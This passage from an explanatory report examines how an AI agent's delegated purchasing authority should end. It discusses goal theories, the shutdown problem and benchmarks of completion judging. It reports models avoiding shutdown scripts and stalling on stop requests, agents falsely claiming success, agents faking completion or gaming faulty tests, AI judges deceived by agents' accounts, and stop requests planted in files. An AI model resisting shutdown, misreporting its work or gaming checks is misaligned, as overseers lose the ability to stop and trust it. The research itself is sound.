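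Where no system can observe a condition, he suggests waiting for a business event instead, such as the end of a conversation about renewing a contract. That event must also be recorded. If it isn't, his proposal falls back to a fixed expiry, which ends the authority whether or not its purpose has been met. He points out that the mandate is still worth having, because it preserves the purpose for auditors and lets someone end the authority of the agent and its helpers together.

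### Whether existing tools are enough

A firm that already keeps a reliable project register may not need a separate purpose record. If its structured authorisation requests include the project number, its policy engine can look up the project before each action and refuse orders once the register shows that the sponsor has cancelled the project.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to add such checks to a firm's existing rules without rewriting them. They treat a delegation as a link between a user and an agent, with conditions attached. If a condition fails when a request arrives, the software treats the link as absent. The agent needs both a valid delegation and permission under the existing rules. Their conditions include expiry times and secure hardware, and the same mechanism could presumably test a project's status if the firm supplied it.

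Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This approach works here only if the server that renews the credentials also checks the project's status.

McGuinness objects that a structured request describes permissions but has no set of states for the task. That is true of the standard request, but in this design the project register supplies the states. McGuinness also concedes much of the point elsewhere, where he describes his proposal as a standard form of what a well-designed deployment "would build anyway". The disagreement is mostly about whether each firm should build the connection itself, and whether its business records are good enough to control access directly.

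If one company runs the agent, the policy engine and the project register, a lookup in the register is simpler than a new service and less likely to be out of date. But fifty agents each making two requests a second would send the register a hundred queries a second, and it was probably built for people to use. If the company saves each answer for a minute to reduce the load, an agent can continue for up to a minute after a cancellation.

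A separate record is more useful when the task crosses several systems or companies. A supplier can't search the firm's project register, but it could check a signed mandate without seeing the firm's other projects. The record can also list every helper agent working under the same grant, so that one decision covers them all. It also keeps the approved purpose out of a project ticket that dozens of people might edit for other reasons.

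In return, the firm has to run another service. If that service fails, it can stop the firm's agents, and an attacker could use it to control them. The firm also has to write the conditions and keep the service's copy of events consistent with the original records. McGuinness deliberately gives each mission one identifier across all the services involved, which lets auditors link the agent's activity but reduces privacy, because the services can link it too.

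For the 40 laptops, the firm could keep the grant as an entry in its purchasing system and check the project register before each order. If the firm later let the agent hire delivery companies that used their own agents, it would have a better reason to set up a separate record.

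## Whether the agent's own goals give it a point to stop

A firm could skip much of this checking if the agent stopped by itself, as a human buyer usually does. Whether it would stop depends on how it treats its goals, and two theories give nearly opposite answers. In the first, an agent keeps a goal until it believes there is no longer any point in pursuing it. In the second, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, and it may never run out of things worth doing.

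Both theories describe ideal agents. Nobody has shown that a language model follows either of them closely.

### Goals with built-in exits

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention partly by when an agent can drop a goal. Its central idea is the *persistent goal*. An agent has one when it believes that the goal hasn't been achieved, wants it to be achieved later, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. Here, "believes" and "wants" are shorthand for a program's state and don't imply that it has a mind.

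With only those two exits, an agent is what Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call fanatically committed. Told to buy 40 laptops for a new office, it would carry on after the firm cancelled the office, because the laptops would still be for sale. A second version therefore ties the goal *p* to a reason *q*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define it in a form that comes to this:

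> PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) = *x* believes *p* is false **and** *x* wants *p* to become true, **until** *x* believes *p* is true **or** *x* believes *p* will never be true **or** *x* believes *q* is false

Often *q* is a larger goal, such as equipping the new office. The three exits match the terms of the laptop grant only in part:

| What the agent comes to believe | In the laptop purchase | Matching term in the grant |
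|---|---|---|
| The goal is achieved | Suppliers have accepted orders for 40 laptops | Ending event: the agent has bought 40 laptops |
| The goal is impossible | Nobody will sell the last two for the money left | None |
| The reason has gone | The firm no longer wants the office | Ending event: the sponsor cancels the office |

The gap in the second row is easy to miss when writing a grant. An agent that gave up would stop ordering but keep its power to order until 30 April. The budget owner could have the grant end if the task becomes impossible, but that is hard to establish, because a supplier might cut its prices next week. It is safer for the agent to report that it is stuck and let her decide.

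The theory also doesn't provide for suspending a goal. An agent that treated the budget owner's approval as its reason for pursuing the goal would have dropped it when she left, and the definition would not make the agent resume when her successor renewed the grant.

All three exits depend on what the agent believes. As with AP2's lost receipts, an agent that never sees the supplier's confirmation may order another 40. If it counts a rejected order as accepted, it stops too soon. In both cases it has followed the theory correctly. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes GOAL, a programming language with the same dependence. After each action, the system deletes any goal that the agent now believes it has achieved, so one false belief is enough to remove a goal. Deleting a goal doesn't cancel a token either, so an attacker who took over the agent could still use its power to order.

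The third exit is the most useful for delegation and the least developed. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse the other reasons for abandoning a goal. Because *q* can stand for anything, the grantor still has to work out which changes should end the job.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) tries to fix another problem, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh had found. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is currently unmet, so it can't intend to repeat an action it has just completed. That would be awkward for the agent that compares two ledgers every night. In practice, a designer can avoid the problem by making each night's comparison a separate goal, much as AgentBound issues a new task delegation for each cycle.

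### A robot without the third exit

*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes a real robot that had no record of the reason for its task. A host asked Alice, an office robot, to let him know when the manager of a research consortium arrived. The manager came, and he and the host were already talking when Alice drove up about ninety seconds later. Alice told the host that the manager had arrived, then asked the manager about his grandchildren.

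The robot had detected the arrival and completed its pending action. It could have dropped the task only if it had both stored a reason for it, such as "the host doesn't know yet", and recognised that the two were talking. A camera that can recognise a conversation doesn't help if the robot doesn't check its output before speaking.

Khalastchi doesn't conclude that the robot should always have stayed quiet. The host might have wanted a formal announcement, and software shouldn't silently cancel an explicit instruction because of a purpose it has inferred. In his other example, a closed door delays a robot on its way to remind someone to take medicine. If the person has taken the medicine in the meantime, the reminder is pointless, but the robot would have to ask to find out, and the answer would be evidence rather than proof.

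Like McGuinness, he recommends keeping a record of each task and the events that end it outside the agent's own plans. An extra reason to do this for agents built on language models is that the software may replace the early parts of a long conversation with a summary, which can omit the task's purpose.

### The duty to tell partners

When several agents share a goal, one of them may learn that it is over before the others do. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. If each has only a private intention, B may recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the view, leaving A to wonder whether B's car has broken down. Worse, if B stops for some other reason, A may assume that B knows the way and drive off.

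Their solution is a *joint persistent goal*. A driver who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved, or can't be, stops pursuing it and takes on a new goal of making that fact mutually believed. Mutual belief means that each driver believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Levesque and colleagues prove that the driver who made the discovery keeps the new goal until the belief is mutual, provided he doesn't change his mind about what he discovered. B therefore has to signal before he turns off. *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe's 1997 application of the theory to teams of software agents, also includes the third exit, so members can't drop a shared goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

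In the laptop purchase, the main agent might have one helper collecting quotes and another booking deliveries. Once the fortieth laptop is on order, the main agent should tell the first helper to stop asking for quotes. A designer could easily have it send the same completion signal to the server that enforces the grant. The signal should also include evidence. According to Levesque and colleagues, a party to a contract must be ready to show that it has met the agreed goal, which is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables. An order confirmation would be better evidence than a message reading "done".

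Their theory has a drawback for delegated authority, though, because a partner who only suspects that the job is over has to keep working until someone tells him it is. Levesque and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a team would break up if its members quit at the first doubt, and that each member can rely on the others to tell him. But they assume that messages always get through. If the message to the quote-collecting helper is lost, the helper may keep requesting quotes for weeks. That is tolerable, but a helper with the power to spend should pause when it can't reach the main agent.

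Their theory gives a precise account of finishing, but it assumes that the members will eventually agree about whether the goal has been met. For cases where they don't, a footnote suggests using *q* as an escape clause, so that the commitment dissolves on an expiry date or when a disagreement can't be resolved.

### Why a maximiser might never finish

Under the second theory, an agent is less able to consider a matter settled. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. When it has made them, it still can't be certain it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, some clips may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. A sensible reasoner never puts the chance of such errors at exactly zero. Since the AI cares about nothing else, it has a reason to count again, and then to build better instruments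 for counting.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in a 2017 talk at Google, using the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In his example, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even after the cauldron looks full, another bucket very slightly raises the probability that it is full. Spilling water on the floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps pouring.

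An agent that maximises expected value takes another step whenever the step raises the probability of success by enough to cover its cost:

> continue if (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *V* > *c*

Here *V* is the value of success, *c* is the cost of the step, and the step raises the probability of success from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 0.009*V*, so the agent continues if the step costs less than that. Suppose the 40 laptops are worth $60,000 to the firm, and each check of the order costs $5 and cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%.

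| Check | Probability of success | Value of the increase | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | From 0.99 to 0.999 | $540 | $5 | Yes |
| Second | From 0.999 to 0.9999 | $54 | $5 | Yes |
| Third | From 0.9999 to 0.99999 | $5.40 | $5 | Just |
| Fourth | From 0.99999 to 0.999999 | $0.54 | $5 | No |

This agent stops after spending $15, which is hardly alarming. It would keep going only if further steps cost it nothing, or if it valued success so highly that no ordinary cost mattered. But a step that costs the agent nothing can easily cost someone else a lot. Suppose the agent could also raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 by buying a spare laptop for $1,500. That increase is worth only $540, so the spare is a bad bargain. But if the agent's score depends only on whether 40 people get a laptop, spending the $1,500 doesn't lower it.

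The calculation also shows that a persistent goal leaves out degrees of confidence. Cohen and Levesque's agent either believes that it has bought the laptops or doesn't. If being 99 per cent sure counts as believing, the agent stops at 99 per cent, whereas no level of confidence settles the question for a maximiser.

### Attempts to make a maximiser stop

The obvious fix is to charge the agent for effort, as the $5 charge did. How well this works depends on how accurate the prices are. Someone has to put a figure on the supplier's wasted time and the water on the workshop floor, and the charge gives the agent no reason to avoid any harm left out. The agent might also avoid the charge by passing work to another program whose effort nobody counts. If the price is too high, the agent stops too early. At $600 a check, it wouldn't make even the first one. These problems are manageable for a purchase,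 because most of the costs are money and the grant caps the total, but they get harder as the agent's possible actions become more varied.

Another repair is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. The firm could ask for any plan that gives at least a 95 per cent chance of getting 40 laptops. An agent that is already 99 per cent sure then has no reason to go on. Bostrom objects that a threshold doesn't exclude plans that do too much. Ordering 4,000 laptops also gives a better than 95 per cent chance of getting 40. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that such an agent could meet its threshold by building a maximiser to do the job. The firm could ask for the cheapest plan that meets the threshold, which would rule out the 4,000 laptops, but the result would then depend on the prices again.

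Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016, limits how unusual the agent's choice can be. The designer starts with actions that people consider acceptable, such as those experienced buyers take, and how often people take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected value and picks at random from, for example, the top tenth. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is among people. So if human buyers order 4,000 laptops by mistake once in a million purchases, the agent will do it no more than once in 100,000.

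Most buyers stop once they have placed the order, so an agent that chooses among their habits will usually stop too. But if it ranks whole plans by their chance of success, the top tenth may consist of the plans of the buyers who checked most obsessively. The bound is also less reassuring for an action that would be disastrous even once in 100,000 purchases. And it covers only a single choice, so if the agent picks from the top tenth separately at three successive steps, a particular sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this, but someone must know the plans beforehand.

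The last repair is to give the agent a bounded task, with a limit on what counts as success and when. A deadline helps more than a cap on the reward. If only laptops ordered by 30 April count, nothing the agent does in May can improve its score. With only a cap of 40 laptops, it could keep working to become surer of reaching 40, as the agent in the table did. An agent with a deadline can still do too much in April, so a designer may want to limit its side effects too. That requires a measure that doesn't penalise useful side effects, because an agent penalised for every change in the office would have a reason to keep the new laptops in their boxes.

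Each of these repairs relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is that it has succeeded. They could make a well-informed agent less excessive, but they wouldn't correct an agent that was wrong about the order.

### Endings that the agent can influence

Using an outside event to tell the agent when to stop creates a different problem if the agent can affect that event. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's model of this, in which a button may switch the agent off. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. An entry in a project register that ends a grant could serve the same function as the button.

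An agent that maximises expected value has an incentive to influence whether its grant ends, unless it values both outcomes exactly equally. Suppose it expects 10 units of value if the grant continues and 4 if it ends, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will close the project this week. Reducing that chance to 20 per cent gains the agent 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 units, so it will interfere unless doing so loses it at least that much. If the two values are reversed, it has the same incentive to bring the ending forward.

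In an office, the agent might do any of three things:

- **Delay the ending.** If the agent's score rises with every discount it negotiates while the grant is open, it may order 39 laptops and keep haggling over the last one.
- **Hasten it.** If the score rewards closing jobs quickly, the agent may accept unsuitable laptops because they are in stock.
- **Fake it.** If the score depends on the register rather than on the laptops, the agent may simply mark the purchase complete.

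A large reward for stopping doesn't solve this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design by Martin and colleagues in which the agent tries to shut itself down, and does so immediately if it can. A purchasing agent built that way would end the grant before buying anything.

The firm can still make some use of the agent's opinion. If the agent reports that it has finished, the system can suspend the agent's power to order and ask someone to confirm. A mistake then causes only a short delay. If the agent reports that it hasn't finished, the system shouldn't extend the grant on that basis, because an agent with a reason to delay would report the same thing.

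Thornley's theorem rests on six assumptions and doesn't need the full theory of expected value. Five of the assumptions are fairly familiar rules of rational choice. One, for example, is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Given all six, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it.

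Thorstad mostly disputes the sixth assumption, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes could prefer to continue until someone asked it to stop. The request would also give the agent new information, since people who ask it to stop may know of a danger it has missed.

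Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes disobeys differs greatly from one so indifferent to people that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He is discussing human extinction, and his argument is weaker for office work. A note cancelling a laptop order contains no warning of disaster, so an agent that wanted to help might reasonably suspect a clerical error and carry on.

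*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It compares ending, which gives a reward once, with a state that the agent can keep revisiting. Suppose the reward is 10 for ending and 4 for each visit to the other state, and the agent discounts the future so steeply that the total value of all its visits is only twice the reward for one. Revisiting is then worth 8, so the agent prefers to end. If the two rewards are swapped, ending is worth 4 and revisiting is worth 20, so the agent prefers to continue. For every set of rewards that makes an agent stop in a new situation, at least one other set makes it continue.

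Despite the title, this is a theorem about idealised training. According to Thorstad, the result assumes that every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely, as though training taught an agent nothing about situations it hadn't met. That seems a poor description of language models, which do apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an older proof by Turner and colleagues, that knowing how an agent would behave under most possible values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

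### An agent with no preference about length

Thornley's own proposal is to remove the agent's motive for hastening or delaying the ending. He would train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (complete courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent prefers three coins to two if both take five steps, but has no preference between three coins in five steps and two coins in two steps.

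Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short run and a long one would choose the short run if someone added a coin to it, but Thornley's agent still wouldn't prefer either. It therefore has no reason to give up coins or effort to make its run longer or shorter.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026. They trained agents in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. By stepping on a certain square, the agent can postpone the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues gave each agent two scores:

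> Usefulness = the sum, over each length *l*, of Pr(*l*) × (coins collected in runs of length *l* ÷ the most an agent could expect in that length)

> Neutrality = − the sum, over each length *l*, of Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*)

Usefulness is highest when the agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely. The agents came close to the maximum on both. The result comes from real trained agents, so it is more than a theorem, but a board with a few coins is much simpler than the work of a purchasing department. The paper by Cullen and colleagues extends the work to language models.

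Thorstad's objection is that the agents pay for this in performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100:

| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long run | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes each run half the time | 50.5 | 1 | 1 |

The second agent has the better pair of scores but about half the coins, and the loss grows with the prize for staying on. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which the number of coins captures better. Whether the loss is worth it depends on how likely agents are to resist being switched off. Thorstad thinks the arguments so far haven't shown this to be likely enough.

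The proposal has two other limits as a way to end a grant. First, it doesn't help the agent recognize when the job is done. An agent that picks the length of its run at random might stop after buying 12 laptops, so somebody else would still have to determine when the purchase was over. Second, the proposal concerns how long the agent runs, but a grant usually ends without anyone switching the agent off. If the laptop agent works on other jobs until June, its run is the same length whether or not it loses its power to order on 2 March, so it could prefer to keep that power without breaking Thornley's rule.

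### How trained models respond to a request to stop

Researchers have mostly tested whether language model agents stop when told to. Noticing that a task is complete is harder, and agents get that wrong too.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message told them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how they should let the shutdown happen. The models may have treated finishing the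 list as the more important instruction, which wouldn't require any wish to survive.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven newer models. Thornley is a co-author, but the experiment doesn't test his proposal. The team took records of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop at ten different points, and let each model check a digital signature that showed whether the request was genuine. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The worst result was 11.7 per cent, from Qwen 3.8 27B.

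A few models gave being almost finished as a reason for continuing. On the first set of tasks, this was the stated reason in 14.4 per cent of failures, or about 24 of 21,000 responses. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked for a delay because its completed fix was "unsubmitted". Failures on these tasks also rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, which looks a little like a maximiser's reluctance to leave a task unfinished. But on the second set, failures were most common around the middle. Another model categorised the stated reasons, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these don't establish what drove the behaviour.

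The reason given for stopping also seemed to matter. Of the six requests, the one the models ignored least often on all three sets of tasks was a notice that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. In the developer sessions, they ignored it 0.3 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for a plain instruction to stop. This is what we would expect from Cohen and Levesque's third exit, but the support is weak because each request had a single wording and Qwen alone accounted for nearly all the refusals of the plain instruction. By contrast, some models took a warning that they had nearly used up their budget as a reason to work faster, even though it included an instruction to stop.

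Earlier runs without the signature check went much worse. On the second set of tasks, Qwen failed 47.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 failed 23 per cent of the time, compared with zero when the check was in place. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests to stop in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. When the models had no way to check who had sent a request, those that were best at obeying real requests were also the easiest for an outsider to stop.

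## How well tests and AI judges recognise a finished task

An agent that stops on request may not notice when it has finished its task. A firm can still let the agent judge this, ask a second AI model to read the record of the agent's work, or run a fixed test, such as a count of accepted orders. Any of these methods can end the agent's authority too early by passing an unfinished task as finished, or leave the agent with lingering authority by failing to recognise that the task is over.

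### Agents judging their own work

Most benchmarks record only whether an agent reached its goal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, also scored whether it reported the result correctly. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only what a robot's camera would show, and nothing told it whether an action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, such as "success" or "off", which a program compared with the true state of the house. This test, called VIGIL, gives each model two scores:

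> *W* = the share of tasks in which the goal holds at the end

> *B* = the share of tasks in which the goal holds at the end **and** the agent reports correctly

The difference, *W* − *B*, is the share of tasks that the agent completed without a correct report.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of tasks, but Doubao scored 37.1 per cent on *B* and InternVL only 17.4 per cent. In 201 of the 399 tasks that InternVL completed, it ran out of steps without reporting anything. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further moves around the house. If a grant ended only when this agent reported completion, it would stay open until the time limit for about half of the agent's finished tasks.

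Other models made the opposite mistake and reported success when they had not achieved the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 69.9 per cent of tasks, with more than three false reports for each correct one, and GPT-5.4 did it in 54.0 per cent. Among the ten models the team analysed most closely, the agent had made no progress towards the goal in 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with more than two correct reports for each false one.

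The difference between the scores can mislead a buyer. Claude Sonnet 4's difference was only 4.1 points, mainly because it completed so few tasks that it had little to misreport. A firm needs to know both how often an agent falsely says it has finished and how often it finishes without saying so.

Better information about individual actions helped some models much more than others. When the team told agents whether an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Gemini's score on *B* rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its score rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

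These models are no longer the strongest. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 25 simulated robot tasks, again with a hidden check on the outcome. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 73.3 per cent of its attempts. Lyu and colleagues still list judging whether a task is complete among the agents' difficulties. In some failed attempts, the robot made the movements the agent asked for but did not achieve what the task required.

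Customer service is closer to the work that firms delegate. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled flight changes, refunds or phone problems. In 616 of the 1,730 failed conversations, or 36 per cent, the agent claimed to have completed the task, for example by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this *false success*. He identified the claims by matching text patterns, and human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5 per cent of a sample.

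False success made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the result. That suggests an independent check helps, although the telecoms tasks may differ in other ways.

The 36 per cent is the share of failures in which the agents falsely claimed success. The share of all their claims that were false was lower, because the agents usually succeeded. They completed the task in 8,146 conversations. If they announced every one of those successes, 616 of their 8,762 claims were false, or 7 per cent. Had they succeeded only half the time and made false claims in the same share of their failures, 26 per cent of their claims would have been false. So a firm can't assume that an agent's claims will be as reliable on a job it often fails as they were on easy refunds.

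A program can catch some false claims by checking whether the model called the necessary tool. In one test in *Empty Commitments*, a 2026 paper on assistants that promise what they can't deliver, models had a tool for saving a user's preferences, but in 10.4 per cent of responses they claimed to have saved a preference without using it. An agent that does part of a task and claims to have finished it is harder to catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs in which agents oversold their work were 1.8 times as likely to miss a planted defect as runs that touched every file.

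When several agents work together, each may leave the checking to another. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, published in 2025, sorts such failures into 14 types, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes its basis as 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to agents that investigate faults in computer systems. Four of the types concern the end of a task:

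| Type of failure | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| The agent stops too early | 6.2% |
| The agent checks its output incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| The agent checks its output and wrongly approves it | 9.1% |

Missing the end was twice as common as stopping early, and together they account for more than a third of the failures. Missing the end is also more worrying for a firm that lends authority, because an agent that stops early at least stops using its powers.

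### Models judging other agents

A second model can judge whether an agent succeeded by reading its actions, stated reasoning and screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. It mainly measured *precision*, the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that the experts agreed with. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8 per cent, so about three in ten of its "success" verdicts were wrong.

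In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. If the agent's authority to buy had ended with that verdict, the agent would have lost it before making the purchase.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, got better results by changing what the judge reads. Their judge, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then gives a verdict. It ignores the agent's closing message, which often contains false claims. They tested it on six agents' attempts at Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human reviewers 85.7 per cent of the time. On the AgentRewardBench runs its precision was 82.0 per cent, but it was also stricter and rejected many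 successful runs. *StructAgent* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge of the same design, which agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly accepting 7 and rejecting 14.

Two larger comparisons followed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a checklist from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, and then looks for evidence on each item. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs across websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The team also picked out 284 hard runs, many of which the reviewers had disagreed on.

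| Judge | Runs | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | Rosset and colleagues, in-house set | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | In-house set | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | In-house set | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | Set with outside reviewers | 8% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Sun and colleagues, full set | 31% | 3% |
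| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full set | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard runs | 30% | 30% |

The two studies used different runs, so comparing their rows doesn't show which judge is better. The 1 per cent figure probably makes the Universal Verifier look better than it is, because the team refined the verifier by measuring its agreement with human labels on the in-house runs. The 8 per cent figure from the outside set is a fairer measure of its performance.

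A newer model doesn't necessarily reduce both kinds of error. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, much of the change was that the judge became stricter. It accepted 10 per cent of the failed in-house runs instead of 45 per cent, but it also rejected 44 per cent of the successful ones instead of 24 per cent.

Strict judges suit the people who build them, who often use the verdicts to train agents. An agent trained on failed runs that were marked as successes would learn to repeat the failures. Strictness is less clearly an advantage when the verdict decides whether to end an agent's access. If a firm relied on the Universal Verifier alone, the agent would keep its powers after roughly three in ten finished tasks. The finance chief's research agent, for example, could still read unpublished accounts after the board had voted. The firm might prefer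 a judge that sometimes ends access too soon, since the agent can ask for it again. The strict judge is the better choice for the clinic moving nine thousand appointment records, because wrongly judging that task finished halfway through would do more harm.

Human reviewers sometimes disagree too, which limits how well any judge can score. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict 88.4 per cent of the time on 931 phone tasks. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the outside set, kappa was 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the human labels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the reviewers themselves.

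The reviewers changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues infer that the verifier found failures the reviewers had missed. But some reviewers may have deferred to a detailed explanation, so a firm that wants an independent human opinion should collect it before showing reviewers the model's verdict.

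### Why judges believe the agent

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, AI judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Even among the strongest judges, wrong acceptances were about twice as common as wrong rejections.

To find out why, the team varied what the judges could see. Showing them a different selection of screenshots changed their accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's written actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7 per cent of verdicts. The judges were relying mainly on the agent's own account. That account made them more accurate overall, but an agent that has failed will also use it to claim success.

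Advani tested judges on these cases and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when told to check each requirement or given the full specification of the correct outcome. They tended to accept confident phrases such as "successfully updated".

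A much simpler program, which used only patterns of words, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It had learned how false claims tend to read in those services, and did not check whether the refund existed. To train one, a firm would need a collection of its own agents' failures. Advani recommends using such a detector to decide which cases a person should look at, and the evidence supports little more than that.

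Judges that accept confident claims may also teach agents to make them, if developers use those judges in training. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, and notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, a firm should be wary of using a judge to decide when an agent's authority ends if the developer trained the agent with the same kind of judge.

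Cost is less of an obstacle here than the researchers' complaints suggest. Sun and colleagues paid about $100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to judge all 1,019 runs, or roughly ten cents each. That is too expensive for training an agent on millions of runs, but trivial for deciding whether a $57,600 laptop purchase is complete.

### Fixed tests

A test that counts accepted orders gives the same result however confidently the agent describes them. Its weakness is that someone must specify the right answer in advance. The fixed rules in Lù and colleagues' comparison had a precision of 83.8 per cent, higher than any of the AI judges, but they recognised only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gave the correct answer, Acadia National Park, in a full sentence could still fail, because the rule accepted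 only the park's name by itself.

Programming seems to suit fixed tests better, because a program can run the finished code. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real software problems, each with tests for a correct solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That share doesn't apply to the whole set, but even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, would have had faulty tests. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

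If a grant to repair a program ended only when such a test passed, an agent that had written a correct repair could keep its access and go on changing working code. It might even break that code to make the faulty test pass.

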